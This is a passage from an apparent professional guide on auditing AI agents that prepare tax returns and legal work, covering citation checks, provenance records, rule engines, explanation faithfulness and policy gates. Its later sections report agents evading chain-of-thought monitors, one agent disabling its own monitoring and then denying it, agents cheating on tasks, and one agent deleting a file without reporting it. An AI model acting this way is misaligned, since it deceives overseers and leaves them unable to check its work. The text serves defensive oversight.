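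Many of these errors can be found without a language model. When GPT-5 failed to notice that a citation gave the wrong page, and the passage included a quotation, the quotation was absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A firm should first run a plain text comparison of quotations against the cited pages, then use the language model for the remaining checks.

Verma also told the models explicitly to check the page for quoted words and for support. They caught more wrong pages but raised more false alarms. To see what this means in practice, take a document with 100 pincites, five of them wrong, and apply the rates for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on court opinions:

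| Instructions | Wrong pincites caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 5 | 12 |
| Stricter | 4 of 5 | 19 |

With the stricter instructions, the lawyer would read 23 flagged passages instead of all 100 and find four errors, but would miss one. Reading only the flagged passages does not replace reading every passage on which the case depends.

The true detection rates may be slightly higher than Verma reports. Three legal analysts agreed with 84% to 88% of his labels in a small sample, and some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim by chance. Newer models may also do better.

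Both studies leave large gaps for legal and tax work. The errors they used were mostly artificial, and neither study tested whether a checker could find contrary authority that a brief had omitted. Both covered only case law, while a tax agent mostly cites statutes, regulations and IRS guidance. Tax Agent Bench, described in the section on reliability, has a citation component.

### Dead and invented web addresses

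Agents also cite web pages, such as a tax authority's instructions. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited web addresses worked. If an address did not work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called it *stale* if the archive had a copy and *hallucinated* if it had none. This method would misclassify a real page as hallucinated if the archive had never copied it.

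Across ten commercial systems, 5% to 18% of the cited web addresses failed, and 3% to 13% of all addresses appeared to be invented. *Deep research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their addresses, while models with simpler search invented 4.8%. But the study included only two deep research agents. Google's invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's 3.5%, so the average is weak evidence about such agents in general.

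The researchers then gave three models a small program called urlhealth, which makes the same checks, and let them correct their own citations. On 435 questions, the share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 5–16% to under 1%. Between 10% and 20% remained unclassified, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had rejected. Developers should therefore make the software block a failed citation instead of leaving the decision to the model.

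A working address passes only the first of the five checks. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the pages supported the claims.

About 65% of the broken links from OpenAI's agent were stale, so the agent had probably found real pages that later disappeared. An auditor who follows such a link can't tell what the page contained unless the agent's software kept a copy.

### What to store from each search

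The record of where a document came from and which version the agent used is its *provenance*. Without it, a reviewer can check a citation only against whatever the source contains today. For the medical deduction, the firm could keep the following:

| Item | Example | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Section 213, with the name of the database | Whether the source exists |
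| Version | Text that applied to tax year 2025 | Whether the agent used the right law |
| Time of retrieval | 2 April 2026, 11:05 | What was available to the agent |
| Stored copy and its hash | Full text of the section | Whether anyone has changed the copy since |
| Passage given to the model | Subsection (a), on the 7.5% threshold | Whether the model had the text it needed |
| Claim | The first $7,500 does not count | Whether the passage supports it |
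| Later history | No relevant amendment found on 2 April | Whether anyone checked that the law was in force |

The date on which an agent retrieved a law doesn't establish which version it applied. For example, an agent might prepare a return in April 2026 under the law for 2025. If Congress changed the threshold for a deduction in 2027, a link to the current section would make a correct deduction look wrong. Such a link can also make an error look correct if the agent applied a new rule to an earlier year.

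Page numbers in court decisions also depend on the version. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 opened an early copy of a Supreme Court opinion that lacked the page numbers of the published report. It confirmed the quotations but rightly did not judge whether the pincite was correct.

The firm needs to store the exact passage the model received as well as the whole document, because retrieval software often gives the model only an extract. For example, Section 213 sets the threshold for deducting medical expenses in subsection (a) and excludes cosmetic surgery in subsection (d). If an agent wrongly deducted the cost of a facelift, the stored passage would show whether the search had failed to supply subsection (d) or the model had failed to apply it. The firm would fix the search in the first case, and change the model or its instructions in the second.

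A court might overturn a decision between the agent's research and the filing, so the firm should check the decision's later history again just before it files and record the results of both checks.

To check whether an agent has missed or left out contrary authority, a reviewer needs a record of its searches, including those that found nothing, and of the cases it opened but did not cite. The reviewer could then see, for example, that the agent had searched only for decisions in its client's favour. The record can't prove that no contrary decision exists, but it gives the reviewer a starting point for further searches.

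These records need not take much space, since the firm can use one copy of section 213 for every client in the same tax year. The search terms may contain confidential facts, so they belong in the client's own file, and a commercial database's licence may limit what the firm can copy. The retrieval software should write these records automatically. If the firm instead asked the model afterwards what it had read, the model might give a quotation that was never on the page, as GPT-5 did in Verma's test.

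## Tracing a calculation to the rules behind it

A stored copy of section 213 shows a reviewer which law the agent read, but not how the agent got from the law to a figure. If the language model does the calculation, the reviewer has only the model's explanation, which may not match how it reached the number. A developer can instead have the model gather and classify the facts, and have ordinary software calculate the figure by applying written rules. This software gives the same result every time it is run on the same facts, and can keep a *rule trace*, the path from the client's facts through each rule to each figure.

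### Dividing the work

The tax engines that preparers already use are software of this kind. Companies have built only about a dozen of them, according to *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025). An agent takes over the data entry. It reads the documents, questions the client and decides, for example, whether a payment to a dentist counts as a medical expense.

Some research systems restrict the model further. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026), the model picks the clauses that bear on a question and uses its only tool to send them to a rule engine. The engine applies the clauses to the facts, and the model writes up the result.

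For the result to be traceable, each rule has to name its inputs, the condition under which it applies, its effect and its legal source. Two rules are enough for the last steps of the medical deduction:

| | Threshold rule | Deduction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Adjusted gross income | Unreimbursed medical expenses and the threshold |
| Condition | The client itemises deductions | The client itemises deductions |
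| Effect | Schedule A, line 3 = 7.5% of adjusted gross income | Schedule A, line 4 = expenses minus threshold, or zero if that is negative |
| Source | Section 213(a) | Section 213(a) |

Suppose another client of the firm has an adjusted gross income of $80,000, and the agent finds $9,000 of medical expenses. The software calculates:

- threshold = 0.075 × $80,000 = $6,000
- deduction = $9,000 − $6,000 = $3,000

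The trace lists every figure with its origin.

| Figure | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction (line 4) | $3,000 | Deduction rule, applied to lines 1 and 3 |
| Threshold (line 3) | $6,000 | Threshold rule, applied to line 2 |
| Adjusted gross income (line 2) | $80,000 | Form 1040 |
| Medical expenses (line 1) | $9,000 | Sum of the two payments below |
| Payment to a hospital | $7,000 | Hospital bill, which the agent classified as medical care |
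| Payment to a dentist | $2,000 | Dentist's invoice, which the agent classified as medical care |

A reviewer works down from the top and finds that the rules and arithmetic are right, so she checks the inputs. The dentist's invoice shows that the client paid for teeth whitening, which the IRS treats as cosmetic. Once she changes the classification, the expenses fall to $7,000 and the software recalculates the deduction as $1,000, without her having to redo any other step.

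She can also use the rules to decide where to look first. A $2,000 mistake in the expenses changes this deduction by $2,000, but the same mistake in adjusted gross income changes it by only $150. However, the trace has no line for a pharmacy receipt the agent overlooked, so she has to compare the trace with the client's papers to find missing facts.

### TaxLab

*TaxLab*, a test of tax agents from Columbia University's DAPLab, contains 3,142 rules that each connect one field on a form to an official source. The rules cover 63 issues in US federal income tax for individuals. A certified public accountant checked every rule against the source it cites.

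The lab used the rules to build 55 synthetic cases for the 2025 tax year. The accountant designed ten representative cases, and a language model generated taxpayers' facts that would trigger a wide range of rules. Software then applied the rules to each case to produce the correct return and its trace, and the accountant reviewed all 55. A typical pair of cases shares only about a fifth of its issues.

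In the test, an agent has 30 minutes to fill in an empty workbook for a tax return, using some of the facts and a fixed collection of IRS guidance. A simulated taxpayer has the remaining facts and answers only the specific questions the agent asks. An agent that doesn't notice a gap will therefore leave something out or make something up. For example, one agent recorded an insurer's repayment as zero because the client never replied.

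DAPLab tested nine models and scored them in three ways. Two of the measures use only the fields that the accountant marked as important.

| Measure | What it counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Final return accuracy | Returns with the right final outcome on Form 1040 | 81.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Compliance field accuracy | Important fields that are right | 91.9% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Perfect filing accuracy | Returns in which every important field is right | 64.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

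Even the best agent on the strictest measure got at least one important field wrong in more than a third of returns. The first measure can miss such errors because two mistakes may cancel out or a wrong field may not affect the final figure.

Since each important field has a trace, the lab could also see which parts of the law led to errors. Opus 5.5 made errors on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its average rate. The arithmetic for that deduction is trivial, so the errors probably came more from deciding which payments count, or from asking about them. Access to the IRS guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's perfect filing accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, or about four returns out of 55. The lab has not yet released the cases, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

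TaxLab uses its rules to work out the correct answers and grade the agents. The agents prepare their returns without the rules, so their scores are evidence of how well they do with IRS guidance and a workbook. The scores don't show that an agent would do better with a rule engine.

### Models paired with a solver

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on that question. It used 100 invented cases from SARA, a dataset based on nine sections of the US tax code. The task was to calculate how much tax a person owed, and answers had to be correct to the nearest dollar.

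The models worked in three ways. In the first, they read the law and the facts and calculated the tax directly. In the second, they translated both into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a *symbolic solver* (software that derives answers from rules and facts) ran the program. In the third, people had already translated the law, so the models translated only the facts, using five similar cases as examples. If a program failed to run, the system gave no answer.

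To compare costs, the researchers imagined a company that pays for its system's mistakes. They priced each return as follows:

- If the answer was too high, the cost was the whole excess.
- If it was too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the correct tax, the cost was a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- If there was no answer, the cost was $270, the IRS's figure for what an average American spends on filing.
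- Otherwise the cost was zero.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| | Model translates law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| | Model translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| | Model translates law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| | Model translates facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
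| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| | Model translates law and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| | Model translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |

With human-written rules, all three models got more answers right and far fewer wrong. When the models had to translate the law as well, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 gave fewer right answers than when they answered directly, but also fewer wrong ones, because the solver rejected programs that didn't run. That may suit a firm whose accountants can take over the unanswered cases.

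The average costs depend heavily on a few large errors. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each left five cases unanswered in the third method, which adds $13.50 to each model's average. GPT-5's nine wrong answers added about $2, while GPT-4.1's eight added $234. The measure also assigns no cost to smaller underpayments, which a tax firm could not do, and it leaves out the work of translating the law by hand.

Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two methods agreed. GPT-4.1 made no errors when its direct answer had to match the one it reached with human-written rules, but it answered only 47 of the 100 cases.

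Newer models gain less from a solver. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on SARA, again with human-written rules. All twelve calculated more amounts correctly with the solver. GPT-4o rose from 10% to 82%, but GPT-5.1 rose only from 82% to 83%. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a section applies to someone, all twelve did better without the solver.

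The solver helped more when the researchers changed numbers in the law and in the cases. GPT-5.1's score fell from 82% to 66% without the solver, and from 83% to 77% with it. The researchers suspect that models had seen the original cases in training, and found signs of this in every model they checked. A tax agent faces new thresholds every year, so the scores on the altered cases are probably the better guide to its performance.

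Both studies favour the solver because SARA's correct answers come from the same human-written rules that the solver uses, so a mistake in those rules could not count against it. The dataset's creators also edited the law to remove ambiguity. The results mostly measure how well a model can turn a short, clear story into data, which is easier than working from a client's receipts.

Without a solver, a good set of rules may not help the strongest models much. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tax problems with the facts scattered across several files. In one version, the agents received a checked list of the relevant rules and how they fit together. In the other, they had to find the rules in the original documents. The scores combine the correctness of the answer with a grade for the reasoning. Tencent's HY3 scored 85.8% with the list and 62.5% without it, while GPT-6.1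 Sol scored 86.4% with it and 85.9% without it.

### Rules that a model writes

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the rules from IRS forms and instructions, because translating tax law by hand is slow. The system turns each computed line of a form into a separate function. It runs the functions on sample returns completed by people, compares every line, and has the model rewrite any function that gives the wrong value. After up to 20 rounds, the team tested the finished code on returns the system had not used.

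When GPT-6 calculated 2025 tax returns directly, using web search, it got 66% entirely right. The code it wrote got 95% right at the first attempt and 100% after repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right directly and 85% with code, or 95% when it used a more ordinary debugging method. Code written by Qwen 3.6 8B, a small model, got no returns right. Judging by the percentages, the team appears to have tested direct answers on about 50 returns and the code on about 40, so the comparison is only approximate.

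The perfect score also covers less of the law than it seems to. The full set of test returns used 93% of the computed lines but only 73% of the *branches*, the alternative paths the code can take depending on the facts. The return of a client in an unusual situation might be the first to use one of the untested branches.

An error in code recurs in every return it applies to. In its code for 2024 returns, GPT-5.5 got the refund line wrong, so every return that should have had a refund came out wrong. A model that calculates each return from scratch makes more scattered mistakes, which are harder to find and can't all be fixed at once.

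Models can also cite the legal sources for rules. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a model writes eligibility rules from legal texts and cites a clause for each, and other software applies the rules. If the model gives no valid citation, the system links the rule to the clause with the most similar wording. That clause may be the wrong one, so a trace should mark such links for a person to check.

### Catala

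Most tax software follows the forms. Han and colleagues chose forms too, because they are clearer than statutes and already close to code. But forms carry less legal authority than statutes, and the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky, quoted in Communications of the ACM, says that tax software "does not formalize statutes in a meaningful way." If a client disputes the form itself, a trace that ends at a line on the form is not enough.

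Catala is a programming language for translating statutes directly into code. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed it with lawyers so that each paragraph of the law has its own piece of code, which a lawyer can compare with the text.

Statutes are awkward to program because they usually state a general rule first and the exceptions later. Section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, for example, lets people leave the profit from selling their main home out of their income:

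1. Subsection (a) gives the general rule for people who owned and lived in the home for at least two of the last five years.
2. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the amount to $250,000.
3. Paragraph (b)(2) replaces this with $500,000 for some married couples who file jointly.
4. Paragraph (b)(3) removes the benefit if the seller already used it for another sale in the previous two years.

In most languages, a programmer would test for the exceptions first, so the code would no longer follow the order of the law. Catala uses a form of *default logic*, in which a conclusion holds when its condition is true unless an exception applies. The programmer can write the $250,000 limit as the default and add the $500,000 limit as an exception beside the paragraph that creates it. If Congress amends that paragraph, the programmer knows which code to change.

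Merigoux and colleagues wrote out the rules for French family benefits in Catala and found a bug in the government's official software. They did not test Catala with AI agents. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) describes translating law into Catala by hand as labour-intensive and introduces a test of how well models do it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that 88.8% of the code GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. This code followed Catala's grammar but could still have stated the wrong rule.

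### Facts that rules cannot settle

A rule engine applies its rules to whatever facts it receives. If the agent wrongly classifies tooth whitening as medical care, the engine will calculate a deduction for it without flagging an error.

Contradictory facts are easier to catch. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted conflicting statements into SARA cases, such as that a couple filed jointly when they were also described as filing separately. The models calculated the tax directly and could decline to answer. The four most accurate models still gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time, without indicating that anything was wrong.

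In a separate request, the researchers then asked the same models only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Stopping the calculation whenever a model reported a conflict lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points. A firm could run the same check before sending facts to a rule engine. The check would not catch the agent's classification of the whitening, because nothing else in the file contradicts it.

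Other questions have no answer that software could look up. Lawyers call a term *open-textured* if its meaning depends on judgment in each case. For example, a company may deduct a "reasonable" allowance for salaries, and section 213 allows a deduction for some lodging during medical treatment only if the lodging is not "lavish or extravagant under the circumstances". A programmer can write a rule with a yes-or-no input for whether lodging is lavish, but somebody still has to choose the answer. The trace should record who chose it, on what evidence, and whether a person reviewed the choice.

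Inputs of this kind aren't always obvious. *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of legal cases with programs that solve them, acknowledges that the line between stating facts and analysing the law is not entirely objective. For example, "The client paid for dental treatment" reads like a fact but already contains part of a legal conclusion.

### Errors in the rules and the cost of updating them

People who turn rules into programs also make mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines the reference programs and answers in nine public tests of rule-following. In one test, RuleArena, a tax form requires the taxpayer to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The reference program left out the zero rule, so in one case it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this one rule changed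 27 of the 300 answers.

The same omission in the medical deduction would not change the result for the client with $9,000 of expenses. For a client with the same income but only $5,000 of expenses, it would produce a deduction of −$1,000 and increase her taxable income.

A program can also reach the right total by applying the rules incorrectly. In a *DeonticBench* case, Alice could claim $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for her father, Bob. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, which gave the same $4,000 total, so a check of the final tax did not catch the error. A reviewer reading the trace would see two entries for Bob.

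Checking against a second version of the rules can help, but the mistake may be in the second version. Han and colleagues took 50 lines from tax forms and compared the code that Opus 5.5 had written for each with a reference version. They proved that 43 pairs always gave the same result and found cases in which the other seven differed. The model was wrong in six of those seven pairs. In the seventh, the reference version gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a $400,000 amount when the instructions said $200,000. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) likewise compares formal versions of a law by the decisions they produce. A firm could compare two tax engines this way and have an accountant examine only the cases where they disagree.

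Rules also need constant maintenance. OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, grew from 14,114 lines of form code for 2024 to 16,060 for 2025, an increase of 14%. Some changes replace a single number with a new calculation. The limit on deducting state and local taxes was a flat $10,000 for most people in 2024. For 2025 it became $40,000, reduced by 30% of income above $500,000 but never below $10,000. Building such software from scratch costs far more. Han and colleagues report that the IRS spent $16 million and more than two years on Direct File, its free filing service.

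A firm that buys its rules from a vendor avoids most of this work, but it should record which version of the rules produced each return. If the vendor later corrects a rule, the firm can search its traces for every return that used the faulty version and recalculate only those.

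## Whether an agent's explanation can be trusted

A rule trace accounts for the steps that ordinary software took, but a language model supplied some of the inputs. In the medical deduction, the model decided that the client's knee operation was medical care. If the partner asks why, the agent will write a fluent answer that cites section 213. That answer may be legally correct even if the model decided for another reason, such as a similar expense on last year's return.

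### Four kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for four quite different things.

| Explanation | In the medical deduction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, written before the answer | A passage working out that a torn ligament is an injury and its repair is medical care | The model may leave out something that influenced it. |
| Justification, written after the answer | The note on the return that cites section 213 | The model had already decided when it wrote the note. |
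| List of sources | Section 213, the clinic's bill and the client's email | A source on the list may have had no effect. |
| Test of what would have changed the output | Rerunning the agent with a different version of section 213 | It shows how the agent tends to behave, not what happened on the day. |

A language model chooses each token based on the text before it, so reasoning written before an answer, often called a *chain of thought*, can influence that answer. But the model also does a lot of computation that never appears as text, and nothing ensures that the written reasoning includes everything that affected the answer. A justification written after the answer can't have influenced it.

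Even if the retrieval software writes the list of sources, the list shows only which documents the model was given. The credit team described by Guda and colleagues needed to know which documents had contributed which factors to a decision, and by how much, and a list of sources can't show that.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually determined the output. It can be faithful without being legally sound, and vice versa.

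### Sound reasons and actual reasons

A judge reading a brief wants to know whether the authorities support the argument. Lawyers routinely choose a conclusion first and then look for authorities to support it, but that order makes no difference to the judge.

US tax penalties can depend on whether a position was justified or on the taxpayer's actual reasons for taking it. A taxpayer can avoid some penalties if there was "substantial authority" for her position. Treasury regulations treat this as an objective test, so her own beliefs are irrelevant, and a justification written two years later is useful if the authorities existed at the time. Another defence, reasonable cause, depends partly on good faith. A taxpayer who says she relied on professional advice has to show that she did, and a memo the agent writes after the IRS contacts her can't show that.

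When a lender refuses credit, Regulation B requires it to report the factors it actually considered. Guda and colleagues point out that a lender can report the wrong factors in good faith. If someone plants a misleading value in a document and it sways the agent, the lender may send the applicant reasons that it believes but that had little to do with the refusal.

A tax firm also needs faithful explanations for itself. Suppose the agent treats every bill from a surgical clinic as medical care. Its note on the torn ligament is correct, and the IRS would have no reason to object. But the agent would also deduct the next client's facelift. A partner who had read the first note would have wrongly concluded that the agent checks what each operation was for.

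### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a known influence, because they can't simply read the model's reasons from its internals. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its explanation mentions the professor.

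faithfulness = switches to the cued answer that the explanation attributes to the cue / all switches to the cued answer

If 30 answers out of 100 switch to C and 12 of the explanations cite the professor's remark as a reason, the rate is 12 / 30, or 40%. But models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. If 5 answers in 100 switch to C when the researchers just repeat the question, then about 5 of the 30 switches probably had nothing to do with the remark, and the explanations for those switches correctly omitted it. The rate would then be closer to 12 / 25, or 48%.

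The best-known results on *reasoning models*, which write a long reasoning text before they answer, come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the cue in only 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) extends this work to a range of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compares the reasoning text with the final answer. In three models, the cue appeared in the reasoning text but was almost absent from the final answer.

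| Model | Reasoning texts that acknowledge the cue | Answers that acknowledge the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, but the gap between their reasoning text and their answers matters for record-keeping. The partner or client receives the answer. A firm that stores only the answer may discard the agent's only record of what influenced it, so the firm should also keep the reasoning text if the vendor makes it available.

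The overall rates in *Lie to Me* depend on the scoring method. With Claude Sonnet as the judge, the models were faithful 69.7% of the time. With a second method, which combined text matching with a locally run model, the figure was 82.6%. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on cues that push a model to agree with somebody's opinion. In these cases, a model might write that the user favours B, work through the problem and then choose B, and a reader can't easily tell whether it has acknowledged the opinion's influence or only repeated the question. A vendor's claim that its agent is "83% faithful" therefore means little without the scoring method, and a buyer can't compare figures from two vendors that used different methods.

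In every model family, explanations were also less likely to mention social pressure than to mention cues that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for professional firms, where social pressure is common. A partner who types "I assume the whole clinic bill is deductible" gives the model this kind of cue without meaning to.

### What reasoning texts still reveal

Reasoning texts have been good at exposing misconduct, even though they leave out so much. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to monitor a coding agent for cheating. The second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 60% when it was limited to the agent's actions and output.

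Task difficulty can reconcile the two sets of results. A model can follow a professor's hint without working anything out, so it need not mention the hint. Cheating on a programming task takes planning, which tends to appear in the model's written reasoning. In 2025, the evaluation group METR tested this by making the cues too complicated to use without written reasoning, and the models' reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the cues. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites consistent results from a test called MonitorBench, in which cues that mainly affected the final answer were harder to detect than conditions that shaped the steps leading up to it.

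*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for usefully monitoring a model's reasoning text. Two of them are that the text exists and that the model needs it for complex reasoning. The paper proposes that developers regularly disclose evidence on each condition, so that customers would learn if a new model no longer met one.

That could well happen, because stronger models can do more without writing anything down. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra produces shorter chains of thought "that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", and that more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors, though largely in tests where they were instructed to try, and it thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

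An admission in the agent's reasoning text deserves much more weight than the absence of one. If the agent writes "the client has not replied, so I will enter zero for the insurer's repayment", the partner has found an invented fact and should correct it. If she finds nothing suspicious, she has learned little, especially on an easy question such as the 7.5% threshold, which a model can answer from memory. Finding nothing is somewhat more reassuring when the client lived in three states and changed jobs twice, because the agent could hardly prepare that return without working through it in writing.

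Reviewers also need enough context to understand an agent's reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning texts and summaries helped to predict whether an answer was correct, but how much they helped varied substantially with how strong the reader was and whether it could see the original prompt. A firm that passes reasoning texts to a second model for checking should also give that model the instructions and the client's documents.

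Training could make a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out a training objective meant to make reasoning easier to monitor. A firm that rents its model has no control over this training and may not hear about it, which is another reason to record each change of model.

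### Replacing the source

A firm can run its own test of the agent's explanation for the medical deduction. The agent's note attributes the $3,000 figure to section 213. If the agent did base the figure on that section, giving it an altered version of the section should produce a different figure.

The older version of the law, under which the deduction would be only $500, is a good replacement, because a stale database might really contain it. The firm copies the client's file into a test system with email and filing switched off, and makes sure that the old text can't find its way into the live library. It then runs the agent many times on each of four versions:

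1. the current text of section 213
2. the current text with the wording changed but not the meaning
3. the older text, with the 10% threshold
4. no text of section 213 at all

The reworded version is a control. If the agent's answer changes as much when only the wording changes as when the law itself changes, the firm has learned that the agent is erratic and still can't conclude that it follows the law it reads.

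Nobody appears to have published results of such a test on a tax or legal agent, so the figures here are invented. Each version had 20 runs.

| Version of section 213 | Claimed $3,000 | Claimed $500 | Stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Reworded | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Older | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| None | 15 | 0 | 5 |

The older text clearly changed the result. If the 40 answers from the two versions were shuffled and dealt at random into two piles of 20, all 12 of the $500 answers would land in the same pile only about once in 22,000 deals.

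The evidence for a difference between the current text and no text is much weaker. The number of runs that claimed $3,000 fell from 19 to 15, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The firm would need more runs before concluding that removing the section makes any difference.

Suppose the agent's note cited section 213 in every run on the older text. In 12 of the 20 runs, the citation was faithful because the agent applied the text it had been given. In six others, it claimed $3,000 even though that text led to $500. It may have remembered the current threshold or found it in another document, such as the instructions to Schedule A. Those six answers are right under current law, but an agent that overrides its sources from memory will also do so in the year after Congress changes the threshold, when its memory is out of date and the source is correct.

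An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If the agent still claims $3,000 without section 213, other documents may contain the same rule. To find out, the firm has to change all of them together. The result also doesn't make the deduction wrong, since section 213 still permits it. And 20 identical answers can't rule out a small effect, because a source that changed the answer in 14% of runs would still leave all 20 unchanged about 5% of the time.

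In many firms, a tax engine applies the threshold, so changing the text of the law would not change the figure. The rule trace already shows where the figure came from, so the firm should instead test the model's decisions. For example, it could replace the client's email and the clinic's bill with versions that describe a facelift. If the agent still claims the deduction, it was not relying on the torn ligament, even if its note cites the injury.

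The firm can also test for influences that the explanation omits. It could add a message in which the partner assumes that the whole bill is deductible, run the agent another 20 times, and check whether the deduction grows and whether the note mentions the message. This may be the more revealing test, given what *Lie to Me* found about social pressure.

These tests show how the agent behaves over many runs, but they can't establish why it claimed $3,000 on the return it transmitted on 9 April. They come closest if the firm kept the exact inputs and can still run the same model, which the vendor may have withdrawn by the time the IRS asks. Running four versions 20 times each also takes 80 runs for a single question, so it makes more sense for a firm to test each common type of decision, and retest when the model changes, than to test every return.

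### An agent's account of its own conduct

Partners will also ask an agent what it did and whether it kept to the rules, but the agent's answer is a poor substitute for the log. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

One incident can't show how common such behaviour is. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 20 models. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as reported in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far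 Less Than Rivals* (2026).

The exact rates are uncertain because each variant of a scenario had only five runs. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the best and the worst is far too large for that. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

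The cheating rates depend heavily on the model inside a product. Two of Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points, so a vendor that switched to a cheaper model could change how far a firm should rely on its agent's reports, without changing the product's name or the tone of those reports. The rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat on tax returns, because the scenarios weren't drawn from tax work. They also don't measure whether an agent lies about cheating afterwards.

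In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A tax agent that has to clear the warnings on a draft return could similarly delete the entry that triggered one. If it then told the partner that no warnings remained, that would be true, and she would have to compare the draft before and after the agent's changes to discover the deletion.

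## Checking an action before it takes effect

Comparing two drafts of a tax return can reveal a deleted entry before filing, but the firm can't recall the return once the agent has transmitted it. A *policy gate* is software outside the agent that checks an action before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

### How a policy gate works

When the agent is ready to file the client's return, the gate works like this:

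1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as "transmit draft 7 for client 3316". The software that connects the agent to its tools passes the call to the gate and waits.
2. The gate reads the name of the tool and the *arguments*, which are the details the agent supplied, such as the draft and the client.
3. It checks the call against the firm's structural policies.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a person decides.
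5. It records the decision. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the record contains the arguments, the result of every rule, the version of the policy and a unique number that matches the request with its record.

The gate in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) also uses the caller's identity, role and number of recent calls.

A list of permitted tools is not enough, because the same tool can transmit a signed or an unsigned return. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) makes this point about agents that manage computer systems. A command that sets how many copies of a program run is routine, but setting the number to zero stops the program.

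Ordinary software applies the gate's rules, so the decision doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's reasons sound. The gate should *fail closed*, meaning it blocks the action if it can't read the records it needs or write its own records. The drawback is that a broken log server on the 15 April tax deadline would stop the whole firm from filing.

The gate checks only the calls that pass through it, so the firm should give its e-filing credentials to the gate's software and not to the agent.

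### A rule for Form 8879

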